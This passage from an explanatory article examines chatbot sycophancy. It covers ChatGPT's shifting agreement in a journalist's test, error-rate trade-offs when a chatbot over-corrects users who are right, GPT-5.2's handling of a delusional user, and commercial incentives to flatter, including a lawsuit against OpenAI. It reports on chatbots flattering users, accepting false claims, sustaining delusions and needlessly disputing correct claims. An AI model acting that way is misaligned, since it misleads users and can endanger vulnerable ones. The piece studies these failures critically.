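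Users disagree about whether ChatGPT still flatters. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it replied that it agreed "with part of that". When she said the opposite in a new conversation, it replied "Broadly, yes." It qualified both answers, and it challenged her claim that AI writing is easy to spot even after she mentioned her 15 years as a technology journalist. These were a few informal conversations, but the small shift towards her opinion is a kind of sycophancy that users would rarely notice, because most people ask only once.

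### Correcting too much

A test of whether a chatbot agrees with false beliefs also needs to include users who are right. Otherwise, a chatbot that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

Suppose 80% of users' claims are correct. One chatbot agrees with 95% of the correct claims and 20% of the false ones, while a second agrees with 70% of the correct claims and 5% of the false ones. The second is much less sycophantic, but it wrongly disputes 24% of all claims and wrongly accepts 1%. Its total error rate is therefore 25%, compared with 8% for the first. It could still be the better choice when accepting a false claim is far more dangerous than disputing a true one, such as when a user believes that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

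The agreement penalty can cause this failure if a developer applies it to the wrong prompts. Suppose a user is right and the chatbot agrees with them 95% of the time before tuning. If agreeing and disagreeing otherwise earn the same reward and $\beta$ is 1, a one-point penalty lowers agreement to 87%. With the same penalty and $\beta$ at 0.1, the chatbot would contradict this user nearly every time.

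Candour can also be needlessly cold. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's formal manner could weaken the relationship that helps a user accept an intervention. They also warn that if a chatbot encourages a user's delusion for weeks and then suddenly denies everything, the user may feel abandoned and may keep the belief anyway.

GPT-5.2 found a good compromise when Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation. It refused to present the simulation as real and instead drafted a letter in which Lee told them that his thoughts had been frightening and that he needed help. This letter contradicted Lee's belief but served to make his family understand him, which he may well have wanted.

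### Whether flattery pays

Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that people would return to a chatbot that pleases them, which may give companies a financial reason to tolerate sycophancy. In October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed features that make ChatGPT extremely accommodating to keep people, including minors, using it for as long as possible. Tom's Guide reported the allegation in *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*.

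The history of GPT-4o gives some support to the commercial argument. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o, but protests led it to keep the model for paying subscribers, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. The protests don't prove that users missed the flattery, since they may have liked GPT-4o's style or grown attached to a familiar model.

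Flattery also creates problems for a company. Users' complaints helped force the rollback in April 2025, and Digital Trends counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. People who use a chatbot for work have reason to leave if it approves a contract with a mistake in it. The incentive to flatter is probably strongest for companion apps and personal advice, where users want comfort and may never discover that the advice was bad.

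Before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its customers still used it, or about 800,000 people if the figure refers to all of ChatGPT's weekly users. This percentage probably understates demand for the model. Only paying subscribers could use GPT-4o, so the share among them must have been higher. They also had to select it themselves, and most other subscribers may have kept whichever model ChatGPT gave them.
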